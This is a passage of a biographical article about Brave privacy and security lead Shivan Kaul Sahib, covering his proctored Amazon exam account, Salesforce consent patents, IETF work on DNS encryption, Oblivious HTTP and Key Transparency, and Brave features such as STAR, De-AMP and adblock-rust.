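# Shivan Kaul Sahib: a career in privacy engineering, internet standards and AI browser security

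## Education, first jobs and the move into privacy engineering

Shivan Kaul Sahib is a software engineer who leads privacy and security at Brave Software, which makes the Brave web browser. He is best known for disclosing, with Brave colleagues in 2025, security flaws in agentic browsers, whose AI assistants can open pages, click and type for the user. For about seven years before that, he worked on consent databases, encrypted network traffic, ad blocking and technical standards.

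Sahib says he is vice president of privacy and security at Brave, whose browser blocks ads and trackers and, by his count, has over 100 million users. Brian Bondy and Brendan Eich founded the company in 2015, according to Bondy's GitHub profile. Sahib's field, privacy engineering, means building and reviewing technical systems so that they collect, expose and keep less personal data. He also works in three standards and research bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body that writes the internet's technical protocols and publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) is its sister body for longer-term research, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets standards for the web and browsers.

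Most of the public information about Sahib's early career comes from his own blog, which leaves some dates out. According to Quartz's *The ridiculously invasive virtual testing process used by Amazon*, in late 2016 he was a senior at McGill University in Montreal and had already interned at Salesforce, the business software company, and Ericsson, the telecoms equipment maker. No reliable public source gives his degree or when he finished it. He blogged in May 2016 about taking Laurie Hendren's compiler design course, so computer science was at least part of his studies. His other posts from those years mostly describe small tools and workarounds, including a way to get unlimited airport Wi-Fi by editing a web address.

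After McGill, Sahib joined Cisco, the network equipment company, in Ottawa. In *2018*, his review of that year, he wrote that he had spent a year there programming in C. A July 2017 post about a quirk of C suggests that he had started by that summer. His job included implementing IETF specifications for model-driven telemetry, in which network devices stream measurements about themselves in a format defined by a shared data model. That work led him to take part in the IETF itself, and he later held a fellowship with the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19.

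In 2018 he moved to Vancouver and joined Salesforce's Privacy and Data Governance engineering team. He does not give the month, but Salesforce filed a patent application with him as an inventor on 24 September, so he had probably arrived by the end of the summer.

### The Amazon interview

Sahib had his first public success as a writer on privacy while he was a student looking for work. He had applied to Amazon for a job as a software development engineer, and the second round was an online test monitored by a remote proctor from ProctorU. He published his account of the test on 7 December 2016.

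By that account, the proctor had Sahib install software that handed over control of his whole computer, including the mouse. The proctor closed his running applications, changed his settings to block screenshots, and took over his camera and microphone. Sahib then had to lift the laptop to show his desk, and the proctor told him to clean it because Amazon allowed no written material nearby. When Sahib suggested, half joking, that he take the test on his bed, the proctor said he could if he first removed the sheets to show that nothing was underneath. He could not have pen or paper, and his phone had to be far behind him, where the proctor could see it.

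The test never started because its opening video, a simulation of working in a team, did not load. The proctor spent 20 minutes refreshing the page. When Sahib said he wanted to quit, the proctor told him to wait for a log-out procedure. Sahib waited longer, then revoked the proctor's access, switched off his Wi-Fi and deleted the software.

He left because of the broken video and the long wait as well as the intrusion, and admitted that he would have carried on if the video had worked. Good programming jobs were scarce for someone who lived outside the Bay Area and had no North American citizenship. It troubled him afterwards that he had agreed to all of it just to apply for a job. He called this the normalisation of privacy violation.

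Sahib said the post reached first place on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. Boing Boing's *Interviewing for Amazon* (2016) reprinted part of it two days after publication. Quartz did more reporting and spoke to ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland. The company served more than 900 institutions and proctored about a million tests a year, and McFarland said most of the very large academic institutions worked with it. He defended the methods by saying that determined cheaters were getting better at cheating. One student had stuck a note just below the webcam, and the proctor caught it only by noticing where the student was looking.

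Business Insider's *Amazon's online job exam takes control of your laptop* is less reliable. It says Sahib was applying for an internship and names the proctoring company as Proctorio, whereas Sahib and Quartz both name ProctorU. Every report relies on Sahib's word for what happened during the session, and he had no screenshots, for the reason already given. McFarland's defence presents close inspection of the test-taker as normal practice, which at least makes Sahib's account easy to believe.

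Amazon did not at first respond to Quartz, but a spokesperson later said that the company had recently stopped working with ProctorU. Sahib added a note to his post saying that people inside Amazon had told him of an overhaul of its interviews, and he praised the company for responding to feedback. Amazon's statement, as Quartz reported it, included no date or reason for the decision, which may have come before the post.

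### Consent tools at Salesforce

Salesforce sells customer database software to other companies. Sahib's team built tools to help those companies respect their users' opt-outs, partly to comply with the law and partly because satisfied customers spend money. In his review of 2018, he wrote that privacy arguments inside the company usually ended quickly once someone pointed to Facebook and asked whether Salesforce wanted that kind of press.

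Sahib is one of five inventors on a Salesforce patent, *Techniques and architectures for managing privacy information and permissions queries*, which describes how an opt-out can be lost in a sales database. The database may hold the same person as a contact, a lead (a possible customer) and a personal account. Each record has its own settings for calls, email and so on, and these can disagree because staff create and edit the records at different times. In the patent's example, a salesperson asks, "Can I email lead Marla Hay?" Hay's contact record has "Do Not Email" switched on but the other two do not, so a salesperson who checks only the lead record will email someone who asked not to receive email.

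The patent sets out three ways to settle the conflict:

- The most restrictive record wins, so a single opt-out means no.
- The majority wins, which in Hay's case allows the email by two records to one.
- The most recently updated record wins.

Only the most restrictive rule guarantees that an opt-out holds wherever the customer happened to register it.

A company also wants to find out which of its customers it can email, and checking every record of every person takes too long for a live answer. The method in the patent copies the consent settings in advance into one summary table. Each row holds the person, the record that the setting came from, the channel (such as email), the purpose (such as tracking), the original setting, and a combined setting that takes the person's other records into account. A background process watches the source records and updates the table when one of them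 changes, so a query reads only that table. The patent also describes a four-step check that goes from general to specific. The company checks whether it may market to this person at all, then whether it may do so by email, whether it may use this address, and whether it may write about football. The check can stop at the first refusal.

Salesforce received the patent on 4 January 2022 and has a product that works in much the same way. Salesforce's *Consent* documents the Consent API, a programming interface that gathers settings from a person's contact, lead and other records and returns the least permissive one. The documentation does not credit individual engineers, so Sahib's part in the product is an inference. A European patent record supports that inference. *Aggregating consent across records for responding to consent requests* (Sahib, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists Sahib first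 and describes a request made up of a set of identifiers and a proposed action, the same form as a call to the Consent API. Salesforce's newer documentation, *Compile Multiple Types of Consent Settings*, still covers the interface.

The interface combines records only when the database links them, so it will miss an opt-out on an unlinked duplicate. It returns only an answer, which the company still has to act on.

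Patent Leaderboard's *Shivan Kaul Sahib* lists six US patents in his name, granted between January 2022 and February 2024. The patents overlap somewhat. Two have the same title, and another two have titles that differ by one word. Each has four or five inventors from the same small group, and the list does not show who contributed what.

During these years Sahib also helped to maintain *tough-cookie*, Salesforce's open-source library for parsing, storing and retrieving cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise a visitor. The library is for programs written in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. Sahib describes himself as a former maintainer and puts its downloads at 30 million a week, a figure that reflects how many other programs depend on it. The library had an earlier author, Jeremy Stashewsky. Salesforce's *Releases* credits Sahib with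 four changes in version 4.1.0. Three were housekeeping documents (a changelog, a security policy and a code of conduct), and the fourth added to the handling of special-use domains, which are reserved names such as "localhost".

After working on consent, he moved to infrastructure, where he worked to prevent a company's DNS from leaking sensitive customer data in transit. DNS, the Domain Name System, turns names such as example.com into network addresses. He does not name the company or give dates for this job, but a 2023 speaker biography at USENIX, a computing association, also mentions earlier work on DNS encryption. The same interest led him to co-author a 2021 standard for encrypting DNS transfers.

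### Five kinds of privacy engineer

By January 2024 Sahib had held several jobs that all went under the name of privacy engineering and had little in common day to day. Sahib, in *What they talk about when they talk about Privacy Engineering*, tried to bring some order to this. He began with the reasons companies have for paying such people, in what he took to be descending order of importance for most of them:

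1. **Obeying privacy law.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual global revenue. California's law caps the penalty at $7,500 per violation, but by his reading each affected customer counts as one violation.
2. **Staying out of the news.** Reviewers ask whether the company would be happy to see a lawful feature on the front page of the *New York Times*. It is the Facebook argument from his Salesforce days in a more general form.
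3. **Building trust with users**, who spend more with companies they trust.
4. **Building new products that protect privacy**, including tools for other businesses.

He derived five archetypes from these needs. The last column of the table below matches them with his career. The match follows from his descriptions of his jobs, but he did not make it himself.

| Archetype | Typical work | Needs served | Sahib's own jobs |
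|---|---|---|---|
| Product privacy engineer | Features such as ad blocking, VPNs and privacy dashboards | New products; for dashboards, also law and trust | Consent tools at Salesforce; features at Brave |
| Privacy infrastructure engineer | Tracing where user data goes, automating its deletion, encrypting it | Law, news | DNS protection |
| Privacy reviewer | Questioning designs before launch: what data, for how long, with what consent | Law, news, trust | Reviews at Brave |
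| Privacy red teamer | Trying to break the privacy of a finished product | Law, news, trust | None in his account |
| Privacy incident responder | Dealing with leaks and the legal duty to disclose them | Law, trust | None in his account |

The consent tools are the hardest to classify. They were a product that Salesforce's customers could use, but the patent's central summary table tracks scattered data, which Sahib counts as infrastructure work. He allowed for such overlaps, since a reviewer who sees several teams each write their own code for deleting data may build a shared tool for all of them. He thought red teaming was rare, and as far as he knew, only Meta, Google and TikTok had dedicated teams. One of his examples of this work is pressing a "Delete My Data" button and then checking whether the data has gone from every database.

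All this is one practitioner's opinion, and he gave no figures for how common each archetype is. The best available check is *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (Samarin, Narla and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 27 people in the United States between late 2023 and late 2024. The researchers accepted anyone working full-time who considered themselves a privacy engineer, whatever their job title, and let the interviewees define the work.

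Like Sahib, most of the study's interviewees said that the role has no settled definition, and some wrote code while others mainly gave advice. The study also supports Sahib's belief that most privacy engineers, especially at the largest companies, do review. All but a few interviewees spent a significant part of their time reviewing products and giving advice. But almost as many described assessing threats and risks as central to their work, and some ran red-team exercises as part of it. The archetypes therefore look more like tasks that one person combines than separate jobs, at least outside the few companies large enough to have a team for each.

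Samarin and colleagues also found more friction than Sahib's essay suggests. He presents privacy work as meeting needs a company already has, but many of their interviewees said they had to argue for it against colleagues who wanted to release features quickly or collect more data. Some said privacy got attention only after an incident or a regulator's inquiry. They also had trouble showing their worth, since success often meant that nothing had gone wrong. Much of their job was turning laws such as the GDPR into technical requirements and explaining engineering to lawyers. Sahib mentions working across legal and engineering teams as one part of the reviewer's job, while Samarin and colleagues place it close to the centre of the profession.

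The agreement between Sahib's essay and the study should count for slightly less because the sources are not fully independent. Nandita Rao Narla, the study's second author, proofread the essay and made suggestions. The interviews also lean towards Sahib's part of the industry. Half of the interviewees worked in organisations with at least 100,000 people, and 56% lived in California. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and personal referrals, and they warn against treating the results as statistics for the whole field.

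They found that privacy engineers in legal departments could rely on regulation but struggled to get technical changes made, while those in engineering departments found it easier to shape system design but harder to persuade the lawyers. Sahib worked on the engineering side at Salesforce and later at Brave.

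## Work on internet and web standards

Sahib's job at Cisco brought him to the IETF, where he found a group of human rights advocates writing about how technical standards affect people's rights. In his review of 2018, he wrote that he loved the idea and started volunteering with them. ARTICLE 19, which led the human rights work at the IETF, then supported him as an "Internet of Rights" fellow. He went to three IETF meetings in 2018 and published an essay on user consent in WebRTC, the browser technology for live audio and video calls.

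### HTTP status code 451

A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a page it cannot find. In February 2016 the IETF standardised code 451 for pages withheld because of a legal demand. The number refers to *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about book burning. In 2017 Sahib and six co-authors reported on how websites were using the code, and he then wrote an Internet-Draft to make it more informative. The Register covered the proposal that October in *IETF mulls adding geoblock info to 'Bradbury's code'* (2017).

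The last version of *New protocol elements for HTTP Status Code 451* (Sahib, 2018) proposed two additions to the existing standard, which lets a response identify who carries out a block, such as an internet provider. Sahib wanted the response to also identify the authority that ordered the block and list the countries where the block applies. If an Indian court ordered a provider to block an article, a reader would see the names of the provider and the court, and the country code IN. Software can also read these labels, so researchers could use them to count blocks and compare countries.

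Eric Rescorla, who wrote the TLS 1.3 encryption standard, complained that the draft gave no format for the country list. In *Re: Comments on draft-451-new-protocol-elements-01* (2017), Sahib replied that he had left gaps partly to attract such comments. He later settled on country codes because national governments order most blocks.

The proposal never became an RFC. Nottingham (2020), writing as a chair of the IETF's HTTP group, recalled that the group showed little interest in the draft, but the wider community showed enough for an area director, a senior IETF official, to sponsor it instead. The draft never got through that process, and he did not say why. Nottingham and his co-chair suggested a small revision of the 451 standard itself. The IETF's page for the draft now marks it as expired and dead.

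### Encrypting DNS zone transfers

Sahib had more success with RFC 9103, which the IETF published in August 2021. He is the third of its five authors.

The DNS records for a domain make up a zone, which may list the domain's website, its mail servers and the organisation's internal machines. Organisations keep the zone on several servers so that the domain still works if one fails. The primary server has the master copy, and the secondary servers fetch it in what engineers call a zone transfer:

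1. The primary tells a secondary that the zone has changed, or the secondary checks on a timer.
2. The secondary asks for the zone's serial number, which goes up with each change.
3. If that number is higher than its own, the secondary requests the data. It can ask for the whole zone or only the changes.

Before RFC 9103, standard transfers sent this data unencrypted. An ordinary DNS query reveals one name, but a full transfer gives an eavesdropper the whole list. *DNS Zone Transfer over TLS* gives "Person-laptop.example.org" as an example of a name that exposes an individual. Other names can reveal an office's location or a business relationship. The zone also contains the network address of every machine in it, which makes it easier to choose targets for an attack. An older safeguard, TSIG, signs messages with a shared secret. This lets the primary reject strangers' requests for the zone,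 but TSIG does not encrypt anything, so an eavesdropper can still copy the data.

RFC 9103 specifies how to send zone transfers over TLS, the encryption that protects https websites. The secondary opens an encrypted connection and verifies the primary's identity. The primary then checks the secondary, either by its certificate or by its network address together with a signature such as TSIG. Every server that copies the zone must use TLS, because one unencrypted transfer can expose the whole zone. The RFC acknowledges that this is hard to enforce and audit when different organisations run the servers.

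An eavesdropper can still use the size and timing of the encrypted transfers to estimate how often a zone changes. Filler data can disguise the size, but the rules for using it were left to later work. Traffic patterns can also reveal a primary server that its owner has tried to hide. An attacker can sometimes rebuild the zone without a transfer by sending many queries to a public server.

A February 2021 draft of *DNS Zone Transfer-over-TLS* (Toorop, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) lists Sahib at Salesforce, while the final RFC lists him at Brave. Salesforce was therefore probably the unnamed company where he had worked on DNS leaks.

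Sahib says on his page *Recent work* that he added support for the standard to NSD, an open-source name server. NLnet Labs' *NSD 4.3.7rc1 pre-release* announces the feature without crediting individual programmers. One user replied that operators could not fully meet the RFC's conditions until NSD could refuse unencrypted transfers. BIND, another widely used name server, has supported encrypted transfers since version 9.18, according to *Encrypted Zone Transfers*.

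### What a chair decides

Much of Sahib's standards work since then has been as a chair. He has co-chaired three groups:

| Group | Purpose | Co-chairs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious HTTP (IETF) | Hiding a user's identity from the server that answers a request | Sahib and Richard Barnes | Concluded in 2026 |
| Key Transparency (IETF) | Detecting false encryption keys | Sahib and Prachi Jain | At work in March 2026 |
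| Privacy Enhancements and Assessments (IRTF) | Privacy research | Sahib, Sara Dickinson and Allison Mankin | Active in mid-2026 |

Sahib's own profile still describes him as a current chair of the Oblivious HTTP group, which the IETF has closed.

An IETF chair runs meetings, judges whether participants broadly agree and moves documents to the next stage, but does not decide alone what goes into a protocol. *Oblivious HTTP* (Thomson and Wood, 2024) is the working group's main standard. Thomson and Wood wrote it while working at Mozilla and Cloudflare. Sahib was its document shepherd, the person who guides a finished draft through approval. The approval notice (IETF, *Oblivious HTTP*) lists three topics that needed long discussion. The group moved two of them, at least in part, to separate drafts. It judged agreement from meetings, the mailing list and comments on GitHub.

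In June 2025, Sahib (2025) invited the HTTP group to comment on an extension for sending messages in pieces during its "last call", the final chance to object within a working group. The IETF's *Protocol Action* records that the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a panel of senior IETF officials, had the authority to approve the extension. The extension was awaiting publication when the IETF closed the group. A chair can affect the outcome by deciding when an argument is over, but has to answer to the participants and the steering group for that judgement.

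### Oblivious HTTP and Brave's AI chats

Oblivious HTTP separates the user's identity from the content of the request. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant about a medical symptom:

1. The browser encrypts the question with a public key that belongs to a server called the gateway. Only the gateway can decrypt it.
2. The browser sends the encrypted question to a second server, the relay. The relay sees the user's network address but cannot read the question.
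3. The relay forwards the question from its own address. The gateway decrypts it and passes it to the service that will answer. They can read the question but see only the relay's address.
4. The gateway encrypts the answer and returns it through the relay. Only the browser can decrypt it.

The service also cannot tell from the connection whether two questions came from the same person. According to the IETF group's charter, neither protection holds if the relay and the gateway collude by sharing their information.

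In October 2026 Brave began using Oblivious HTTP in Leo, the AI assistant in its browser. Sudhanshu K (2026), in *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats with GLM 5.3 Flash*, reported that the browser encrypts a user's chats with the GLM 5.3 Flash language model on the user's device, so even Brave cannot read them. Oblivious HTTP cannot do this alone, because something has to decrypt the question before a model can answer it.

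Brave therefore combines it with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect. Privacy Guides' *Brave Announces Verifiable and Transparent TEE Support in Leo* (2025) explains that users can get cryptographic proof that their request is running in such an environment and on the model they chose. Brave began offering these environments in Leo in November 2025, using Nvidia hardware through the company NEAR AI.

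Sahib's known connection to the October feature is that he co-chaired the group that standardised the protocol.

Oblivious HTTP is not well suited to chats because the group designed it for short, separate requests, such as DNS queries, that a server does not need to link. An AI assistant needs the earlier messages to follow a conversation, so either the browser resends them or the service links them. The protocol also cannot hide the identity of users who type their own names.

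### The argument of "Trust issues"

While co-chairing the group, Sahib criticised the direction of this kind of work in *Trust issues* (2023), an essay in the Meatspace Press collection *Eaten by the Internet*. In one example, a woman called Alice visits an abortion clinic's website. An ordinary encrypted connection still reveals to the server both who she is and what she is reading, and a leak could endanger her. Newer protocols divide those two facts between two organisations.

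Sahib objects to who those organisations are likely to be. A company that wants to protect its users in this way needs an outside partner that promises not to share what it learns. The partner must also handle a lot of traffic, so that each user is hidden among many others. Content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of websites on servers around the world, already handle that much, but they are expensive to build and only a handful of big ones exist. Sahib calls this new business "trust-as-a-service". He fears that small organisations will not be able to afford it, and that users will have to rely on a company they have never heard of.

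He does not think this is inevitable. His model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit project that made web encryption free and almost universal by giving websites the certificates they need for https. He hopes that non-profits will also run the new privacy services, and that researchers will develop protocols that are cheaper to operate.

The history of Oblivious HTTP supports part of this argument. Cloudflare, a large CDN company, employed one of the protocol's two authors and built an early implementation. In the talk *Oblivious HTTP*, Cloudflare researcher Meunier (2026) describes how the protocol ended up in products from Apple, Google, Mozilla and Meta, most of them among the largest technology companies in the world. Users of these products have no practical way to check that the operators of the relay and the gateway are keeping their promise.

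His worry about cost looks weaker. He warned of standards so expensive that only a company the size of Google could deploy them, but Brave is far smaller and uses this one. Free implementations exist in two programming languages. The group also excluded general web browsing from the protocol's scope, so a relay mostly forwards small messages and should need much less capacity than a network that delivers video. Still, Brave has so many users that its example is little guide to what a charity could afford. A small organisation would also have a problem that money does not solve, because a relay with a few dozen users can hide each of them only among the others.

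Brave's sealed processors reduce the need to trust whoever runs the AI model, but users must then trust hardware from Nvidia, another very large company.

### Key Transparency

The Key Transparency group works on a weakness in encrypted messaging. If Alice wants to write to Bob, her app requests his public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to him, from the messaging service. A dishonest or hacked service could send her a key of its own instead. Alice's app would encrypt the message with the false key, and the service could read it, encrypt it again with Bob's real key and pass it on without Alice or Bob noticing.

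Under Key Transparency, the service would keep a record of each account's keys, and users' apps would check that everyone sees the same record. If the service adds its false key under Bob's name, Bob's app finds a key he never created. If it shows the false key only to Alice, her record differs from Bob's, and comparing the two reveals the swap. McMillion and Linker (2024) promise in *Key Transparency Protocol* that the system will either prevent such interference or detect it in good time. Detection may come after the service has read some messages.

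Under the IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)*, checks should also need little or no effort from users, and the record must not let strangers find out who has an account.

Sahib has chaired the group from the start, at first with Orie Steele. IETF's *KEYTRANS* records that Prachi Jain joined when Steele moved to another IETF post. The group had planned to submit its main protocol for approval by November 2025. According to IETF (2026), the document on the overall design had passed the group's last call by March 2026, but the protocol was still under revision.

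### The privacy research group

Sahib has co-chaired the IRTF's Privacy Enhancements and Assessments Research Group since it began. In *IRTF Announcement*, Dickinson (2018) invited people to an informal first meeting in Montreal that July and named herself and Sahib as chairs. She gave a Salesforce email address for him on 5 July, so he had joined the company by then. Sahib counts the later Bangkok meeting as the first. It included speakers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Tor Project and Princeton University. Colin Perkins (2019) announced in *PEARG approved as a full IRTF Research Group* that the group had gained full status after a review in July 2019.

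The job of the IRTF's Privacy Enhancements and Assessments Research Group (pearg) is to bring new privacy techniques from universities and open-source projects to the people who write protocols, and to advise IETF groups that ask for help. It can publish research and advice but not internet standards. Its IRTF page lists three RFCs and four expired drafts as of mid-2026. Sahib is the shepherd for one of the expired drafts, on how to measure the internet without harming its users. The IRTF's record of the group shows that he remained a chair while others joined and left.

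### Other drafts and advisory roles

In 2024 his IETF profile listed one RFC, one active draft and ten expired drafts. Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, so an expired draft may be unfinished or rejected.

One of the expired drafts describes STAR, a method for collecting statistics without seeing rare answers. For example, a browser company could use STAR to learn which websites are broken. It could read a site's address only after a set number of people had reported it, so a site that only one person visited would stay secret. The subject is close to his work on Brave's telemetry system.

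Sahib has also worked on domain verification, in which a company such as Google asks a customer to prove control of a domain by adding a code to the domain's DNS records. He blogged about best practice in 2023 and worked on an Internet-Draft on the subject, which had not become an RFC by 2024.

In April 2021 he also blogged about *Establishing the Protocol Police*, an April Fools' Day RFC. The joke is that the IETF cannot make anyone follow its standards. His IETF profile does not list it among his RFCs, and so does not confirm that he was an author.

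*Recent work* lists him as an invited expert in the W3C's Privacy Interest Group, which reviews web standards for privacy problems. His more recent profile says only that he is active in the W3C. It also lists him on the advisory council of the Open Technology Fund's Information Controls Fellowship, which supports research on internet censorship and surveillance.

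## Privacy work at Brave and promotion to vice president

Sahib probably joined Brave between February and August 2021, because his listed employer in the zone transfer standard changed from Salesforce to Brave in that time. *RFI Response* (Sahib and Snyder, 2022), a reply to a White House request for comments on privacy technology, lists him as a privacy engineer and product manager. A year later, USENIX listed him as a senior research and privacy engineer who built browser features and reviewed the privacy of projects across the company.

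Sahib first managed people in 2024. In *2024 Wrapped*, his blog's review of the year, he said he led the teams for privacy, ad blocking and web compatibility (keeping websites working while the browser blocks their ads and trackers). His team grew by half that year, and he had to lay one person off. He found it harder to write large pieces of code but liked setting the technical direction.

He was vice president of privacy and security by August 2025, when Brave disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. He does not mention that title in the review he posted in late December 2024, so he was probably promoted in the first eight months of 2025.

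Brave's posts about new features usually name the people who worked on them, so readers can often tell his work from his colleagues'.

### SugarCoat

Many websites load tracking scripts that the rest of the page depends on, so blocking these scripts can break the page. Content blockers therefore let thousands of them through, according to *SugarCoat*, a paper by Smith, Snyder and colleagues. Developers of blockers such as uBlock Origin had written harmless replacements by hand, but only a few, because tracking scripts are long and sometimes deliberately hard to read.

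SugarCoat writes them automatically. Brave describes two steps:

1. A tool called PageGraph records what the script does on a real page, including which browser functions it calls and which other scripts it brings in.
2. SugarCoat rewrites the script so that its calls to privacy-sensitive functions go to imitations. If the script asks for stored data about the user, for example, it can get an answer in the form it expects without the real data.

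The script and the page both keep running. UC San Diego's *This Tool Protects Your Private Data While You Browse* says the researchers put rewritten scripts into Brave and found that they protected users' data without breaking pages or slowing them down. The researchers were testing their own tool, which Brave had helped to fund.

Brave names Sahib as one of five people who worked on SugarCoat, but he is not among the research paper's four authors. His *Recent work* page lists SugarCoat under engineering, not research. He therefore probably helped turn the method into software that Brave could ship.

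### De-AMP

Sahib has a stronger personal claim to De-AMP, a feature that skips Google's copies of other organisations' web pages. *De-AMP*, by Sahib and Snyder, credits the work to Sahib alone.

AMP (Accelerated Mobile Pages) is a page format that Google developed to make websites load faster. Google serves the pages from its own computers, so someone who taps a *New York Times* story in the search results may read it on google.com while the page looks like the newspaper's own. Sahib and Snyder objected that this lets Google see more of what people read and misleads readers about whose site they are on. They also disputed the gain in speed, quoting a Google disclosure to the US Department of Justice that AMP pages can load more slowly than pages that use other techniques, although according to the same sentence AMP improves median speed.

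They described three defences, the last of which was still in development:

1. On pages that often link to AMP copies, such as Google's search results, Brave changes the links to point to the publisher.
2. If an AMP page starts to load anyway, Brave recognises the format in the incoming code, stops before it displays anything and fetches the publisher's version.
3. Brave recognises an AMP address before visiting it and goes straight to the original.

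The second defence acts only after the browser has asked Google's server for the page, so Google knows about the visit. But Google's scripts and images do not load, so it learns much less about what the reader does next. The third defence avoids even the first request, if Brave recognises the address.

Brave announced De-AMP in April 2022, according to IAPP's *Brave browser creates 'De-AMP' feature*. Sahib says the announcement reached first place on Hacker News, as his Amazon post had. Search Engine Journal thought the feature came too late, because Google News was already sending readers directly to publishers and Google had opened its Top Stories panel to ordinary pages. Sahib and Snyder had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that Google still set the speed scores that had replaced the AMP requirement and that using AMP seemed to guarantee a good score. Their argument addresses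 Google's power but does not show how many AMP pages Brave's users still encountered. DuckDuckGo, another privacy company, announced its own way around AMP at about the same time, according to Gizmodo's *Brave and DuckDuckGo Now Let You Block Google's Tracking on Articles*.

### Telemetry

Telemetry is the data that a program sends its maker about how it is working. In a 2023 conference talk, Sahib (2023), in *Counting with STAR*, explained how STAR, the subject of his IETF draft, handles a report that walmart.com is broken. K is the number of matching reports that Brave needs before it can read the address:

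1. The browser runs "walmart.com" through a fixed calculation that gives a random-looking number, and derives an encryption key from that number. Every browser that reports walmart.com gets the same key.
2. It encrypts the address with the key.
3. It makes one share of the key and sends it to Brave with the encrypted address. Any K different shares reveal the key, but fewer reveal nothing.
4. When Brave's server has K shares for the same address, it rebuilds the key and decrypts the address.

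The third step uses Shamir secret sharing, which hides the key in a curve and makes each share a point on that curve. If K is 2, the curve is a straight line and the key is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single share doesn't help to find the key, but two shares determine the line. For a larger K, the curve is a polynomial of degree K − 1, which takes K points to determine.

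But website addresses are easy to guess, so a dishonest server operator could run a list of popular sites through the same calculation and try each resulting key. STAR can prevent this by having a second server mix a secret into the number without seeing the address.

Sahib's slides give Brave's reasons for rejecting two better-known approaches. In multi-party computation, several servers each hold part of the data and calculate the result together. He considered it slow, expensive and hard to deploy, and it fails badly if the servers collude. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide individuals. If the noise is added on the user's device, the method needs very many users, and it is poorly suited to collecting exact text such as an address. *STAR* reports that the STAR system was 24 times cheaper than the best existing system in Brave's simulations.

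Putting STAR into the browser took a year and many prototypes. Brave first used it for a single purpose, then extended it to others, including a project in which volunteers share browsing data to improve Brave's search engine. Sahib warned that the encryption does not stop users from sending false reports or hide their network addresses, which the connection reveals unless they use a proxy.

Snyder credits six people with STAR, and Sahib is not among them. His talk was mostly about shipping the system. He probably contributed most to that work and to the IETF draft.

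His objection to multi-party computation has become much less convincing, at least for large organisations. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) describes a system that processes billions of contributions from users of Firefox and other applications. Brave's researchers have also returned to differential privacy. *Nebula* (Shamsabadi) describes a newer Brave system that combines it with a threshold like STAR's.

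### The ad-blocking engine

Brave's ad blocker checks every request a web page makes against about 100,000 rules, called filters. Sahib acknowledged in *Using FlatBuffers to reduce memory usage in adblock-rust* that these filters made Brave use more memory than Chrome, even on old phones. His teams spent much of 2025 reducing this memory use.

The engine, adblock-rust, used to turn the filters into many separate objects in memory, each of which took up some extra space. The engineers moved them into FlatBuffers, a format that packs data into a compact block, so the engine can read a filter directly without unpacking it into new objects. Sahib puts the saving at about 45 MB on both phones and computers in *Brave overhauls adblock engine, cutting its memory consumption by 75%*, which implies that the engine used about 60 MB before the change and 15 MB after it. The engineers also made matching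 requests to filters 13% faster and saved a further 2 MB on desktop computers by sharing resources between copies of the engine.

All these figures come from Brave. The screenshot in the announcement compares the memory of the whole browser process in versions 1.79 and 1.85, so other changes between those versions could explain some of the drop. Sahib wrote the announcement as vice president and credited the work to engineers Mikhail Atuchin, Pavel Beloborodov and Anton Lazarev.

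In April 2026, Sahib's *Firefox browser has started shipping Brave's adblock-rust engine* noted that Mozilla, a rival browser maker, had included the engine in Firefox 149, released the month before. The engine was off by default and came with no filters and no usable controls. It's FOSS's *Firefox Has Quietly Integrated Brave's Adblock Engine* adds that Mozilla engineer Benjamin VanderSloot handled the change, whose title called it a prototype. The site's writer turned the engine on, added two public filter lists and visited Yahoo, where the ads disappeared but left empty spaces.

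Brave publishes its ad-blocking engine as open source, so Mozilla could try it without a commercial agreement. Mozilla's interest is a modest endorsement of the engineering, but the experiment gave ordinary Firefox users no new ad blocking.

### The vice president's job

Sahib says he leads four engineering teams: privacy, security, ad blocking and website compatibility. When he listed his teams in 2024, security was not among them. He is also responsible for security, privacy and compliance reviews, and for answering security questionnaires from companies that want to build Brave's search service into their own products. His external work includes talking to regulators and representing Brave at conferences and standards bodies.

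He calls his teams' work "a key driver" of the browser's growth and says privacy and ad blocking are the main reason people use it. Sahib (2026), in *The privacy inflection point*, put the number of users at more than 110 million in March, and Cubbins (2026), in *Brave browser hits 126 million active users*, reported 126 million for August. If both figures are right and count users in the same way, Brave grew by up to 15% in five months.

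Those totals cannot show why people came. His explanation is plausible because ad blocking is the most obvious difference between Brave and Chrome, but he cites no survey of users. Asking new users why they switched would be a better test than counting them. Brave was also blocking ads before he arrived, and some users may have come because of Manifest V3, Google's newer rules for Chrome extensions, which restrict ad blockers. His teams could claim part of the credit even for those users, since they maintain Brave's built-in blocker, which the rules do not affect.

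### California's browser law

Much of Sahib's known policy work concerns Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends each website a signal not to sell or share the user's personal data. In their 2022 reply to the White House, Sahib and Snyder asked the federal government to support such signals. California already required businesses to obey them but did not require browsers to send them. Privacy Daily (2025) noted that Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox offered the setting and Chrome did not. California's privacy agency explained that without the setting, people have to send a separate request to every business they deal with (CPPA, 2025).

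AB 566, the California Opt Me Out Act, was meant to change this. Sahib says he testified for the bill in the California Assembly. He does not give the date, but it was most likely at the privacy committee's hearing on 1 April 2025, when the committee approved the bill. CalMatters' *AB 566* (2025) lists Brave among the supporters, along with Mozilla and Consumer Reports. Advertising associations and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The Chamber argued that voters had chosen a voluntary system in 2020.

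Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2024 over concerns about phone operating systems. Legislators removed those from the new bill, and he signed it on 8 October 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and makes three main changes:

- Every browser must have a setting that sends the opt-out signal, and a reasonable person must find it easy to locate and use.
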